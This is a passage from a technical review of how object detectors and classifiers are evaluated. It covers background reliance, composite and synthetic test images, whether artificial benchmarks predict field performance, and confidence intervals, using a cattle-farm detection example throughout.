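| Composites, same class | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Composites, random class | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 14.6 |

Training on random backgrounds nearly removed the classifier's reliance on the background and raised its accuracy on images with random backgrounds by 18 points. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 13 points. Training on cut-outs pasted onto fitting backgrounds lowered it by 11 points, so most of the drop came from using cut-outs, and only about 2 points came from losing background information. These photographs mostly show clear objects, and the loss could be larger for distant cows.

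Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate classifiers used backgrounds more but were misled by them less. Among five classifiers trained on all of ImageNet, the most accurate classified 20.6% of images correctly from the background alone, and the least accurate 15.7%. Replacing a background from the right class with a random one lowered accuracy by 7.8 points for the most accurate classifier and 13.6 points for the least accurate. A classifier can therefore use the association between cows and grass and still recognize a clear cow on sand.

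Current classifiers still use backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them and found that accuracy was 12–16 points lower when objects appeared on plain black, white or noise instead of in their original photographs. Six representative classifiers, shown only the backgrounds, picked the correct class from 1,000 options 13.3% of the time. However, an image generator had filled the holes left by the objects. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such programs because they might put the object back, for example by adding an insect to a flower.

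When the team pasted objects into these backgrounds, accuracy was 9–19 points lower for the objects least similar to the original one than for the most similar. They measured similarity by how classifiers represent the classes, and other measures gave different curves. They also examined the evidence from each small patch of the image in one classifier, a vision transformer. In some of its errors, many patches supported the right object, and using those patches to correct the answer raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images studied. These errors best fit the complaint about shortcuts, because the network had evidence for the object and didn't use it. Most of the decline came from other images, in which few patches supported the object.

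### How much context can add to a detector

*Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017) calculates how much a detector's AP could rise if it also knew for certain which other objects were in the image. Suppose a detector gives the same confidence to 100 boxes, 50 of which are right. If another cow is present for 40 of the right boxes and 10 of the wrong ones, ranking those 50 boxes first makes the top 50 80% right, up from about 50%. The paper applies this reranking at every confidence level and searches for the most useful relation for each class.

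For Faster R-CNN on COCO, the best relation could add at most 5.5 points of AP for suitcases, 4.7 for hot dogs, and about 1.5 for zebras and cats. For suitcases, that relation was the presence of another suitcase. With another detector on KITTI street scenes, the limit was 0.7 points for cars, 1.8 for pedestrians and 1.6 for cyclists. Most of the gain on COCO disappeared at the stricter overlap threshold of 0.75. A second suitcase nearby can help show that a box contains a suitcase, but it is little help in judging whether the box is in exactly the right place.

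These limits apply to information added to a detector that already has access to much of the scene. Faster R-CNN may have learned some of the same relations during training, so the small gains don't mean that it uses little context. Barnea and Ben-Shahar also tested only relations between objects, leaving out cues such as grass or the height of the horizon. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that features from outside the object may help with small or hidden objects but can also distort the class when the object is clear enough by itself.

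Ideally, a detector would rely less on unhelpful context and lose nothing on ordinary images. Zlotnikov and colleagues report a result close to this. After they retrained YOLO26M on edited images, it missed fewer objects in ordinary photographs as well. But it also produced 22–36% more detections, some of which may have been false alarms, duplicates or real objects without labels. A farm would need to know which before concluding that the retraining had no drawbacks.

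### Telling useful reliance from harmful reliance

A farm can collect the cows that its detector finds on grass but misses when only the background changes, using paste-back controls to account for the effect of pasting. It can then show people only the part of the image inside each box. If they easily recognize the cow, the background probably outweighed good evidence in the detector's decision. If they can't, the detector may be right to rely on the scene, depending on how often cows appear there and how much harm each kind of error does.

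To settle those cases, the farm can compare its detector with one that relies less on background, such as a version retrained on varied scenes. The farm should test both on its own frames, including empty ones, in known proportions, with each detector set to its best threshold. Suppose the results for one month are as follows.

| | Current detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cows missed in pasture, out of 1,000 | 50 | 80 |
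| Cows missed on the road, out of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 100 | 400 |

If all errors are equally bad, the current detector is much better, with 156 errors against the retrained detector's 482, and its reliance on background is useful. The retrained detector makes four fewer misses on the road but 330 more errors of other kinds, so it is the better choice only if a miss on the road is more than about 83 times as bad as any other error.

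The answer can also change if the herd moves. Suppose the farm opens a concrete yard where its cameras record another 1,000 cows a month. Both detectors miss the same share of cows there as on the road, and the yard adds no false alarms. The current detector now makes 756 errors and the retrained one 682, so the same reliance on background has become harmful, even if all errors count equally.

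## Whether artificial tests predict performance in use

A farm usually has to choose a detector before it has a month of labelled frames to compare detectors on. An artificial test using composites, corrupted photographs or computer-generated scenes, for example, would be a cheap substitute if its results predicted how well detectors perform on the farm.

### Size, ranking and kind of failure

An artificial test might predict how much performance a detector will lose in use, which of several detectors will do best, or what kind of mistake a detector will make. A test can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Suppose three detectors lose 10, 20 and 30 points of recall on composite images and 1, 2 and 3 points on the farm. The composites rank the detectors correctly but overstate every loss tenfold. If the losses are instead 19, 20 and 21 points on composites and 21, 20 and 19 on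 the farm, the composites predict each loss to within two points but reverse the ranking.

Checking the three predictions also takes different data. To check the size of the loss, a tester has to run the same detector at the same threshold on both tests and repeat this at several farms, because agreement at one farm may be luck. To check the ranking, the tester needs many detectors, but the two tests can use different measures. To check the kind of failure, the tester can start with one detector, but someone has to label the farm's frames by condition and separate misses from false alarms. If a detector misses more cows on concrete than on grass in composites, it should also do so among cows of similar size in the farm's frames.

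### Simulated corruptions and real photographs

Claudio Michaelis and colleagues introduced COCO-C, an early artificial test for detectors, in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). It corrupts photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity, using noise, blur, simulated weather, and digital changes such as heavy compression. For classifiers, Taori and colleagues found that improvements on synthetic tests carried over little to real shifts, with a few exceptions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later argued in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) that some improvements do carry over.

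*Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) tests three detectors that accept any class name as text. It uses COCO-C, COCO-O (photographs and artwork) and COCO-DC (the set of generated backgrounds from *ObjectCompose*). The table gives mAP. The COCO-C rows and the row for changed backgrounds are averages of the detailed scores.

| Test images | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
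|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 26.4 | 39.3 | 48.4 |
| COCO-O, all six domains | 16.0 | 23.4 | 41.5 |
| COCO-O, weather photographs only | 19.5 | 37.9 | 33.7 |
| COCO-DC, original photographs | 42.5 | 49.8 | 40.4 |
| COCO-DC, four changed backgrounds | 30.3 | 30.5 | 41.4 |
| COCO-C, all corruptions, mildest | 20.3 | 26.7 | 22.5 |
| COCO-C, all corruptions, strongest | 8.1 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| COCO-C, weather group, mildest | 20.5 | 29.4 | 24.8 |
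| COCO-C, weather group, strongest | 12.9 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

The three detectors rank in the same order on the changed backgrounds as on the COCO-O average, although OWL-ViT and YOLO-World are practically tied on the changed backgrounds. On the weather photographs, however, YOLO-World leads. The mildest simulated weather gives the same order as these photographs, but Grounding DINO leads at the second level of severity and above, so the prediction depends on how much simulated snow the tester adds. With only three detectors, a random order would match the real one a sixth of the time.

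Even this match may be an artifact of how the researchers ran the test. Between the first and second levels, YOLO-World's average score over all corruptions falls by 9 points, while those of the other two detectors fall by 2 to 2.5. Its score on brightened images falls by 6.5 points at that step and by only 3.6 over the next three steps together. Something other than the corruption, such as the size of the images, may have differed between the two runs. The researchers also write in their discussion that YOLO-World leads at every level, but their tables contradict this.

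The simulated weather predicts the size of the loss in the weather photographs better for OWL-ViT than for YOLO-World. OWL-ViT keeps 78% of its COCO score in the mildest simulated weather and 74% in the photographs, while YOLO-World keeps 75% in the simulation and 96% in the photographs. The same calculation would be unreliable for Grounding DINO because its COCO score comes from an earlier paper, which may have used a different evaluation procedure. Grounding DINO has the highest score of the three on COCO but the lowest on the original COCO-DC photographs, even though those also come from COCO.

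Chhipa and colleagues also gave each detector a list of the classes present in each image. A detector that looks only for cows can't falsely report a sheep. A farm would have to use one fixed list for all frames, so the scores leave out some of the false alarms its detector would produce.

### Five detectors on composites and on COCO-O

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors on COCO-O and on their own natural-background composites. The detectors all lost almost the same share of their mAP on COCO-O, between 49.6% and 50.8%. But on composites made from all 4,952 photographs, the increase in missed objects ranged from 23.5% to 71.8%. They conclude that the composites better distinguish detectors by their robustness to changes of context.

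| Detector | Added misses, all photographs | Added misses, single-object photographs | AP kept, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | 23.5% | 158.6% | 92% |
| Deformable DETR | 27.1% | 90.2% | 75% |
| RF-DETR-L | 51.4% | 183.9% | 75% |
| D-FINE-L | 57.0% | 151.5% | 79% |
| Faster R-CNN | 71.8% | 227.1% | 78% |

Part of the contrast arises because the COCO-O figures are losses of mAP, while the composite figures are increases in misses. By AP, four of the five detectors are nearly tied on the composites too, keeping 75–79% of their original score. Counting misses on COCO-O might also have separated the detectors there.

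The composites also don't give a stable ranking. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ detectors without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a detector's two ranks. Between the two columns of added misses, YOLO26M moves from first to third, D-FINE-L from fourth to second, and Deformable DETR and RF-DETR-L by one place each. The squared differences add up to 10, so $\rho$ is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. Random orders of five detectors agree at least this well 22.5% of the time. The two versions use different photographs and classes, which may explain the changes, but a farm wouldn't know which ranking to trust.

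A comparison of five detectors cannot establish much about whether an artificial test predicts performance in use. If such a study found a correlation of 0.7 between scores on an artificial test and a field test, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.98. With 40 independent detectors, it would run from 0.50 to 0.83.

A wide spread of scores on the composites doesn't show that they predict performance in the field, since random scores would also separate the detectors. The composites would have to separate them in the same way as a field test does, and COCO-O isn't a field test. Zlotnikov and colleagues say that the same kind of failure, with more misses and fewer detections, appears on COCO-O, but their comparison reports only the loss of mAP there, not the number of misses.

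### Copies of real scenes

A detector may do worse on synthetic images than on photographs because the synthetic images look wrong or because they show harder scenes. Copying real scenes in a simulator removes the second explanation. *Symmetry Aware Evaluation of 3D Object Detection and Pose Estimation* (Brégier, Devernay and colleagues, 2018) did this for programs that help robots pick parts out of a bin by using depth images to find each part and work out its position and orientation.

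The researchers covered 3D-printed rabbits with markers to calculate where each rabbit lay. They then rendered 308 images that copied real scenes of rabbits on a flat surface. To simulate the depth camera, they rendered a pair of images lit by a virtual pattern projector and calculated depth from them in the same way as for the real camera.

The table gives AP for two detection methods, PPF and LINEMOD+, each with and without a final step that checks the method's 20 best candidate detections. The last two columns show results on other real scenes.

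| Method | Real rabbits, flat surface | Synthetic copies | Real rabbits, cluttered | Real coffee cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPF | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| PPF, with check | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| LINEMOD+ | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| LINEMOD+, with check | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Scores on the simulated copies were within 0.04 of those on the real scenes and ranked the four versions in the same order. The copies were slightly easier, which Brégier and colleagues attribute to the simple materials and lighting in the simulation. But the scores were predictive only for the scenes that were copied. LINEMOD+ scored far lower among clutter, and on coffee cups from another collection both versions of PPF beat both versions of LINEMOD+. Similarly, a farm that tested detectors on a perfect copy of its summer pasture could still choose the wrong one for its winter shed.

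Copying a scene also requires knowing where everything in it is, so a matched test needs labelled real images. The test can still show whether a simulator is accurate enough to use for conditions that the farm hasn't photographed.

Street scenes are hard to copy in computer graphics because they contain many objects and materials. Virtual KITTI, an early attempt, placed buildings and vehicles in the same positions as in parts of the KITTI street scenes. Wrenninge and Unger (2018) considered Virtual KITTI low in realism and complexity. For *Synscapes*, they generated 25,000 new street scenes, simulating light and the camera in detail, without trying to copy real ones.

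Wrenninge and Unger tested a Faster R-CNN trained on KITTI. It had an mAP of 45.6 on KITTI, 20.6 on Synscapes and 6.1 on images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A developer would therefore estimate a loss of 55% or 87%, depending on which synthetic images they used, and couldn't tell from either figure how the detector would perform on a new real street. After further training on Synscapes, the detector scored 57.0 there, so its first score was low mainly because the images were unfamiliar, not because the scenes were too hard. Wrenninge and Unger note that, as a result, testers can't tell whether a detector that misses a simulated pedestrian would also miss a real one in the same situation.

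The evidence on ranking comes from two networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Averaged over 19 classes, DeepLab beat FRRN on real photographs and on all three synthetic sets. But for cars, the class that matters most to many users, the ranking reversed on one synthetic set, Synscapes. DeepLab scored 95.4 against FRRN's 92.2 on real photographs, but 72.7 against 78.7 on Synscapes. Both studies date from 2018, so the gaps may well be smaller with newer simulators.

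### Why rankings often carry over

The straight line that Taori and colleagues fitted to accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is an example of a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Li, whose test of 40 classifiers used the hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds, cites a version by Miller and colleagues that uses the probit function instead of log-odds:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{shift}}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{standard}}) + c$$

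The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy of 50% into 0 and one of 84% into about 1. If the line has slope $m = 1$ and intercept $c = -0.5$, a classifier with 80% accuracy on the standard test gets 63% under the shift, and one with 90% gets 78%. If $m$ is positive and every classifier lies exactly on the line, the shift can't change their ranking. A farm could then choose a classifier by the standard test alone, without needing an artificial test.

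Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the line appears when a benchmark preserves the association between the right label and misleading features such as background. If a benchmark reverses that association, the line should not appear.

In a made-up example, classifier A distinguishes cows from camels by shape and is right 85% of the time on any background. Classifier B also uses the background. It is right 95% of the time when cows are on grass and camels on sand, and 60% of the time when they aren't.

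| Share of photographs with the usual background | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, standard test | 85.0% | 91.5% |
| 80%, new photographs from the Internet | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| 10%, cows on sand and camels on grass | 85.0% | 63.5% |

B leads whenever more than about 71% of the photographs have the usual background. A dozen new test sets from the Internet could all give the same ranking just because people take similar photographs of cows, and the ranking could still be wrong for a cattle farm in a desert.

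The evidence for this argument is mixed. ImageNot, a study Li cites, found that the ranking of network architectures stayed the same on a contrasting dataset. Li's own results also show a fairly stable ranking. On his new photographs, 79 pairs of classifiers had one member that reliably led the other over all combinations of objects and backgrounds. Some classifiers changed places on the hardest combination, but no leader in the 79 pairs clearly fell more than two percentage points behind.

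This is only a partial test of the argument, because the hardest pairing doesn't fully reverse the usual associations. Buildings, for example, are common in real photographs of airplanes. All the classifiers had also trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned similar associations. If every classifier relied on the background as much as B does, reversing the associations would lower all the scores without changing their order.

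The ranking of detectors over a whole test set can also differ from their ranking on part of it. In the made-up example, B leads by 3 points on the new Internet photographs but trails by 25 on the 20% of them with unusual backgrounds. OODSelect, which Li also describes, uses gradients of models' outputs to select subsets of test images. The relations between accuracies in these subsets also held for models not used in the selection, so they aren't just chance patterns among the models that were used. A farm needs the subset that resembles its own frames, and a search that doesn't use those frames may not find it.

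### From ImageNet to ecology

In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) examined whether ImageNet accuracy predicts usefulness to ecologists. He tested 46 pretrained networks on nine tasks, such as identifying plants, recognizing individual beluga whales and naming animals in camera-trap photographs. He left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the features it produced. Most scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

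ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average score across the nine tasks. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both had 86.7% ImageNet accuracy, but on camera-trap photographs DINOv2 scored 30.5 and AIMv2 scored 20.5.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the rank correlation. In one passage, it drops from 0.82 to 0.55 among networks with more than 75% accuracy on ImageNet. The main results give 0.55 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.64) for all 46 networks and 0.42 (0.15 to 0.65) for those above 75%. The main results are more credible because the paper repeats the 0.55 and gives confidence intervals for both figures. These intervals overlap so much that the drop is uncertain.

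Some drop is also expected because the networks above 75% are closer in accuracy, so small differences between tasks can more easily change their order. Still, a developer choosing a network today will choose among the accurate ones, where ImageNet is least useful as a guide.

Stevens estimates that the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy is worse for ecology in 22% of pairs overall and about 30% of pairs above the threshold. He calculates this as $(1-\rho)/2$ using Spearman's rank correlation, but that formula is correct for Kendall's, which counts pairs directly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, Spearman correlations of 0.55 and 0.42 correspond to about 31% and 36% of pairs.

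These results are for classifying ordinary photographs, not for detection or artificial images. Training the whole network for each task might also change how the models rank. Still, the results show that a popular test can be a reasonable guide across a wide range of models but a poor one for choosing among the best.

### Predicting performance without labels

A farm might have thousands of its own frames but nobody to label them, so some researchers try to predict performance from the unlabelled images. One method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), starts with labelled validation images. If a classifier is right on 90% of them, ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of the classifier's answers exceed. If only 70% of its answers on the farm's frames exceed that level, ATC predicts an accuracy of 70%. Another method measures how often different models agree.

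*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets, all for classification. They called a method effective on a test set if its predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the models' true performance.

| Test set | Kind of shift | Effective methods, out of 10 | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | simulated corruptions | 9 | 0.99 |
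| NICO++ | photographs with other backgrounds | 9 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest level | simulated corruptions | 4 | 0.93 |
| iWildCam | camera traps at new locations | 0 | 0.67 |
| TerraInc | camera traps at new locations | 0 | 0.44 |
| Waterbirds | composites, water birds on land | 1 | 0.83 |

Earlier papers had tested these prediction methods mostly on simulated corruptions. Results on CIFAR-10-C suggested that nearly all of them would work, but none reached the threshold on camera traps. The artificial test was therefore a poor guide to which methods would be useful in the field.

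NICO++ and Waterbirds both change the background, yet their results differ greatly. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ mainly changes how the images look, with less change in the relation between image and label. In Waterbirds, the background is closely tied to the label in training, and the test consists of birds on the wrong background. A model that has learned that birds on land are land birds may confidently label a duck on grass as a land bird, and a method based on confidence will predict that the label is correct. This fits the argument of Salaudeen and colleagues, because prediction fails where the usual association between background and label no longer holds. The same problem may arise on a farm with cows in unusual places, even with plenty of unlabelled frames.

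### A study that could settle the question for detectors

Researchers could check whether an artificial test predicts detectors' performance in use by running many detectors on it and in several deployment settings that played no part in its design. For example, they could choose 40 detectors and 12 farms. The detectors should differ in design and training data, because five sizes of one model share many weaknesses and provide less evidence than five separate models. The farms should differ in climate, cameras and ground, because a buyer wants to know how a detector will perform on a farm outside the study.

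The researchers would build the composites, with paste-back controls, and fix each detector's threshold before looking at any farm results. At each farm they would label a random sample of frames, including empty ones, and separately collect extra examples of rare conditions. The same labelled frames can test all 40 detectors, so adding detectors takes far less work than adding farms.

To test whether the composites predict the size of the loss, the researchers would use 11 farms to estimate how losses on composites relate to losses in the field, then predict the results at the twelfth. They would repeat this with each farm left out once. The predictions should be more accurate than those made by assuming that every detector loses the average amount.

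To test whether composite images predict how detectors rank in use, researchers would calculate the correlation between the composite and farm rankings at each farm. They would also measure how much recall a buyer loses by choosing the detector that did best on composites instead of the one that did best on the farm. The detectors would need similar false alarm rates, since a detector can gain recall just by reporting more boxes. To test whether composites predict the kind of failure, researchers would check whether each detector misses the most cows on the backgrounds where it did worst in the composites.

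The composites also have to predict something that the standard COCO score doesn't, because strong detectors tend to do well on every test. Partial correlation removes the part that the COCO score explains:

$$r_{cf\cdot s} = \frac{r_{cf} - r_{cs}\,r_{fs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cs}^2)(1-r_{fs}^2)}}$$

Here $c$ is the composite score, $f$ the field score and $s$ the standard score. Suppose composite and field scores have a correlation of 0.70, and the standard score has a correlation of 0.85 with the composite score and 0.80 with the field score. The partial correlation between composite and field scores, controlling for the standard score, is then only 0.06. A farm that already knew the detectors' COCO scores would learn almost nothing more about their field ranking from the composite scores.

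A smaller study could use existing data. Lekhak and colleagues tested 35 detector versions on landmines in Italy and the United States and found that the ranking changed sharply between the two countries. Researchers could cut the mines out of the Italian images, paste them onto American frames that contain none, and check whether the detectors that did best in the United States also do best on the composites. Success in one country would need to be repeated elsewhere. But if the composites favoured other detectors even with real American ground in the background, few teams would have reason to trust composites when choosing a detector.

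## How to report the results

Until someone runs such a study, a tester can't use a score on composites to predict how well a detector will perform on a farm. Composites can still support narrower claims, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

### Start from the claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A sentence that stays within the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can occur | One image in which people recognize the cow and the detector misses it | "At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed this cow on sand, which all three viewers recognized." |
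| The background causes it | The same cows on old and new backgrounds, with a paste-back control | "Recall was 89% for cows pasted back in place and 71% for the same cows on new backgrounds. Mismatched light may explain part of the difference." |
| Detector A is more robust than B | Both detectors on the same images, with similar false alarm rates, and an interval for the difference between their losses | "On these composites, A lost 6 points less recall than B (95% interval 2 to 10)." |
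| Expect this recall in use | A random sample from the deployment setting, or results for each condition weighted by how often it occurs | "On farms like the 20 sampled, expect the detector to find about 84% of cows at this threshold." |

If a tester prints only the 12 most striking failures from 4,000 composites, a reader may wrongly conclude that such failures are common.

A tester who claims that one detector is more robust should report both detectors' recall on the old and new backgrounds, because the detector whose recall drops less may still find fewer cows.

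A claim about a detector's recall in deployment needs a comparison with the deployment setting, and many benchmarks don't include one. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the articles they reviewed on language-model benchmarks compared their results with a more realistic setting.

### What to put in the report

The tester should first name the reference distribution, for example "out-of-distribution relative to COCO's training photographs", and then describe the deployment setting. If nobody outside the developer knows what images the network was pretrained on, the tester should report that too.

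For composites, a reader needs to know where the objects and backgrounds came from, how the tester chose size and position, how they blended the edges, and what they rejected. Suppose a tester cuts out 230 cows, rejects 30 because viewers don't recognize them, and measures a recall of 71% on the other 200. If the detector would have missed all 30, recall on the full set would be 62%. The reader can judge whether rejecting them was reasonable only if the report gives the rejection rule and the number rejected. The results of the paste-back control should appear beside the main result, with losses and gains counted separately.

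Disagreement between labellers limits what a detector's score can mean. In *RipBench*, Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on beach videos of rip currents, which flow out to sea and can carry swimmers with them. Two experts each redrew labels on 200 frames that the other had labelled. Between 95% and 98% of their matched outlines and boxes overlapped by more than 0.5, but only 52–68% overlapped by more than 0.75. At the stricter threshold, a detector as consistent as a second expert would fail on a third to a half of the objects. Cows generally have clearer edges than rip currents, but a distant cow at dusk may be just as hard to outline.

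The tester should fix the confidence threshold before scoring the test images. Dumitriu and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on separate validation videos and applied it unchanged to the test. Their main score is F2, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ at that threshold and gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The F2 score gives recall more weight than precision. A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.6 scores 0.75, but one with the two values exchanged scores 0.63. The extra weight on recall reflects the judgment that missing a dangerous current is much worse than raising a false alarm.

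Their results also show why a score at a confidence threshold should be reported alongside AP. YOLO26-x beat RT-DETR-l on AP at an overlap of 0.5 (0.479 to 0.448) but scored lower on F2 (0.507 to 0.535). For a farm, recall and false alarms per image are more useful than F2, because the farm can apply its own costs to them. The test also needs empty images that look like the others. Half of the *RipBench* videos show no rip current but have similar water, light and viewpoints, so a detector can't avoid false alarms just by recognizing the kind of scene.

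An overall score can hide opposite results in different conditions. The YOLO26 detectors scored between 0.58 and 0.68 on footage from directly overhead and between 0.11 and 0.37 on footage from water level. RF-DETR-l did best at water level, where it scored 0.80. But the water-level group contains only five videos, so a table of results by condition should give the number of separate videos, animals or sites behind each score.

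Example failures should be chosen by a rule, such as "20 misses drawn at random" or "the 20 misses with the largest cows". In a study of a detector for campus waste, described below, adding a large set of edited training images corrected the result on one of 31 test photographs and spoiled it on seven. Showing only those seven would make the overall result look worse than it was, and showing only the one would make it look much better.

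Finally, the tester should separate planned analyses from those someone thought of after seeing the scores. In his test of background pairings, Li marked every unplanned analysis with a symbol, including the ones that supported his conclusion.

### Cutouts from the wrong photographs

Test images should contain nothing that the detector trained on. Composites make this harder to ensure, because one photograph can supply parts of many images. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report finding an overlap between their training and test images, and give the results from before and after they corrected it.

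A team wanted a small detector for a camera on a recycling bin and had 148 photographs of people holding up waste, split into 86 for training, 31 for validation and 31 for testing. Training on the 86 photographs alone gave an mAP of 69.1 at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Adding 100 images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds lowered it to 56.0. Every real photograph showed a hand and none of the added images did, so the team pasted hands and forearms onto the 100 images and trained the detector again.

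The team's program searched all 148 photographs for the first six hand cutouts, and two came from test photographs. The team discarded that experiment, searched only the training photographs, and found three usable cutouts.

| Hands added to the 100 images | mAP | Change from the same images without hands (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Six cutouts, two from test photographs | 64.7 | +8.8 (0.7 to 18.3) |
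| Three cutouts, all from training photographs | 59.4 | +3.4 (−6.3 to 19.9) |

Hands appeared to help with the first set, but the interval for the second set includes zero, and the team concluded that it had no reliable evidence of a benefit.

Behbahani and colleagues attribute the change to the two test cutouts, but the correction also halved the number of cutouts, and less variety alone could lower the score. The change could also be due to chance. They trained the detector four times with each set, and with the corrected set one run scored 73.9 while the other three scored between about 47 and 60. To isolate the effect of leakage, they would have to compare equal numbers of cutouts from test and training photographs over many more runs. They were still right to discard the first result, because nobody knows how much the detector gained from training on parts of the test photographs.

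The intervals in this study describe variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from having only 31 test photographs. Four runs are also too few for a firm conclusion about training. Even if all four favoured the hands, a two-sided sign test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

Overlap with the training data can also make the drop in recall from the original photographs to the new backgrounds look larger than it is. This can happen in a test made of composites, when a tester cuts cows out of photographs that the detector trained on. The detector then has an advantage on every version of those cows, but probably the largest on the originals, since it has seen those exact images, so its recall on the originals would be too high.

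A tester can prevent both problems by recording the photograph, animal and camera that each piece of an image came from, and keeping everything from one source on the same side of the split. Checking file names isn't enough. Behbahani and colleagues had no record of which photographs showed the same physical object, so the same bottle could appear in both the training and test sets. *RipBench* keeps whole videos together but does not yet identify the beach in each one, so two videos of one beach may fall on opposite sides.

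### Error bars for composites

Suppose the tester repeats the earlier paste-back example on a larger scale, with 200 cows pasted onto each of 20 backgrounds. Recall is again 92% in the original photographs, 89% after pasting back and 71% on the new backgrounds. The last figure now rests on 4,000 composites. If these were independent, the 95% margin would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{4000}} = 0.014$$

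or 1.4 percentage points.

But the 4,000 composites contain only 200 cows. A small cow facing away from the camera will be hard to detect on most backgrounds, so each further composite of that cow provides less new information than a composite of another cow. The correlation within a cutout, $\rho$, measures this. It is 0 if finding a cow on one background says nothing about finding it on another, and 1 if the detector finds each cow either on every background or on none. With $m$ composites of each cow, the design effect is

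$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, $D$ is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 4,000 composites then provide as much information as about 597 independent ones (4,000/6.7), and the margin is 3.6 points instead of 1.4.

The backgrounds cause the same problem, because 200 composites share each one. A patch of driftwood that looks like a cow may affect all 200. Even a correlation of 0.05 between composites on the same background adds 199 × 0.05, or about 10, to the design effect. The effective number of composites falls to about 240, and the margin rises to 5.7 points. With unlimited cows on the same 20 backgrounds, the margin would still be about 4.4 points.

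Instead of estimating these correlations, the tester can resample the cows and backgrounds, as Li did for his composites. For each repetition, the tester draws 200 cows at random from the 200, with repeats allowed, and separately draws 20 backgrounds from the 20 in the same way. Each composite's count is the number of times its cow was drawn multiplied by the number of times its background was drawn. If cow 17 is drawn twice and beach 4 three times, the composite of cow 17 on beach 4 counts six times. If either isn't drawn, the composite is left out. The tester recalculates recall, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

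The tester should draw independent sources. If the 20 backgrounds are photographs of only four beaches, the tester should draw beaches, and the interval will be wider still.

The interval for a difference should be computed using the same draws for both scores. For the 18-point drop from 89% to 71%, the tester scores the pasted-back images and the composites for each draw of cows and records the difference. The same method works for comparing two detectors, where separate intervals can mislead. In *RipBench*, two versions of a program that outlines rip currents scored 0.465 (interval 0.27 to 0.58) and 0.396 (0.21 to 0.52). The intervals overlap heavily, yet when Dumitriu and colleagues compared the two versions on the same resampled videos, the interval for the difference excluded zero. Both versions did worse on the same videos, so much of the variation cancelled out in the difference.

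*RipBench* also shows how much clustering can increase uncertainty. Its test set has 9,559 frames but only 71 videos, and detectors often succeed or fail on a whole video. On one video of a sediment plume, six of 16 detector versions scored zero across 150 frames. The best detector in the study had an F2 of 0.715, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.83. A simple proportion measured on 9,559 independent frames would have a margin of error of less than 0.01.

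The effect isn't always this large. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens next in a video, resampling the 704 videos instead of the 27,000 trials made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide.

### Guidance on intervals for detection scores

Many benchmark papers still give no intervals. Only 16.0% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit medical devices that use AI, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026).

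That study compared common ways of calculating intervals. The researchers took 19 trained models on each of 24 medical tasks, fitted a distribution to each model's results, and treated that distribution as the truth. They drew thousands of simulated test sets from it and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score, which should be 95% of the time for a 95% interval.

The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores, was the most reliable across settings. It did less well on very small samples. With ten cases, its intervals for an average overlap score contained the true value about 88–89% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the traditional interval based on Student's t distribution. A tester who resamples ten farms may face the same problem, no matter how many frames come from each farm.

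The percentile bootstrap was also slow to become reliable for average precision averaged over classes. The same may be true of mAP in object detection, although André and colleagues studied classification and segmentation, which don't require matching boxes. Rare classes are one likely cause. Only two of the 31 test photographs in the campus-waste study show glass, so about 13% of bootstrap resamples would contain no glass, and its AP would be undefined.

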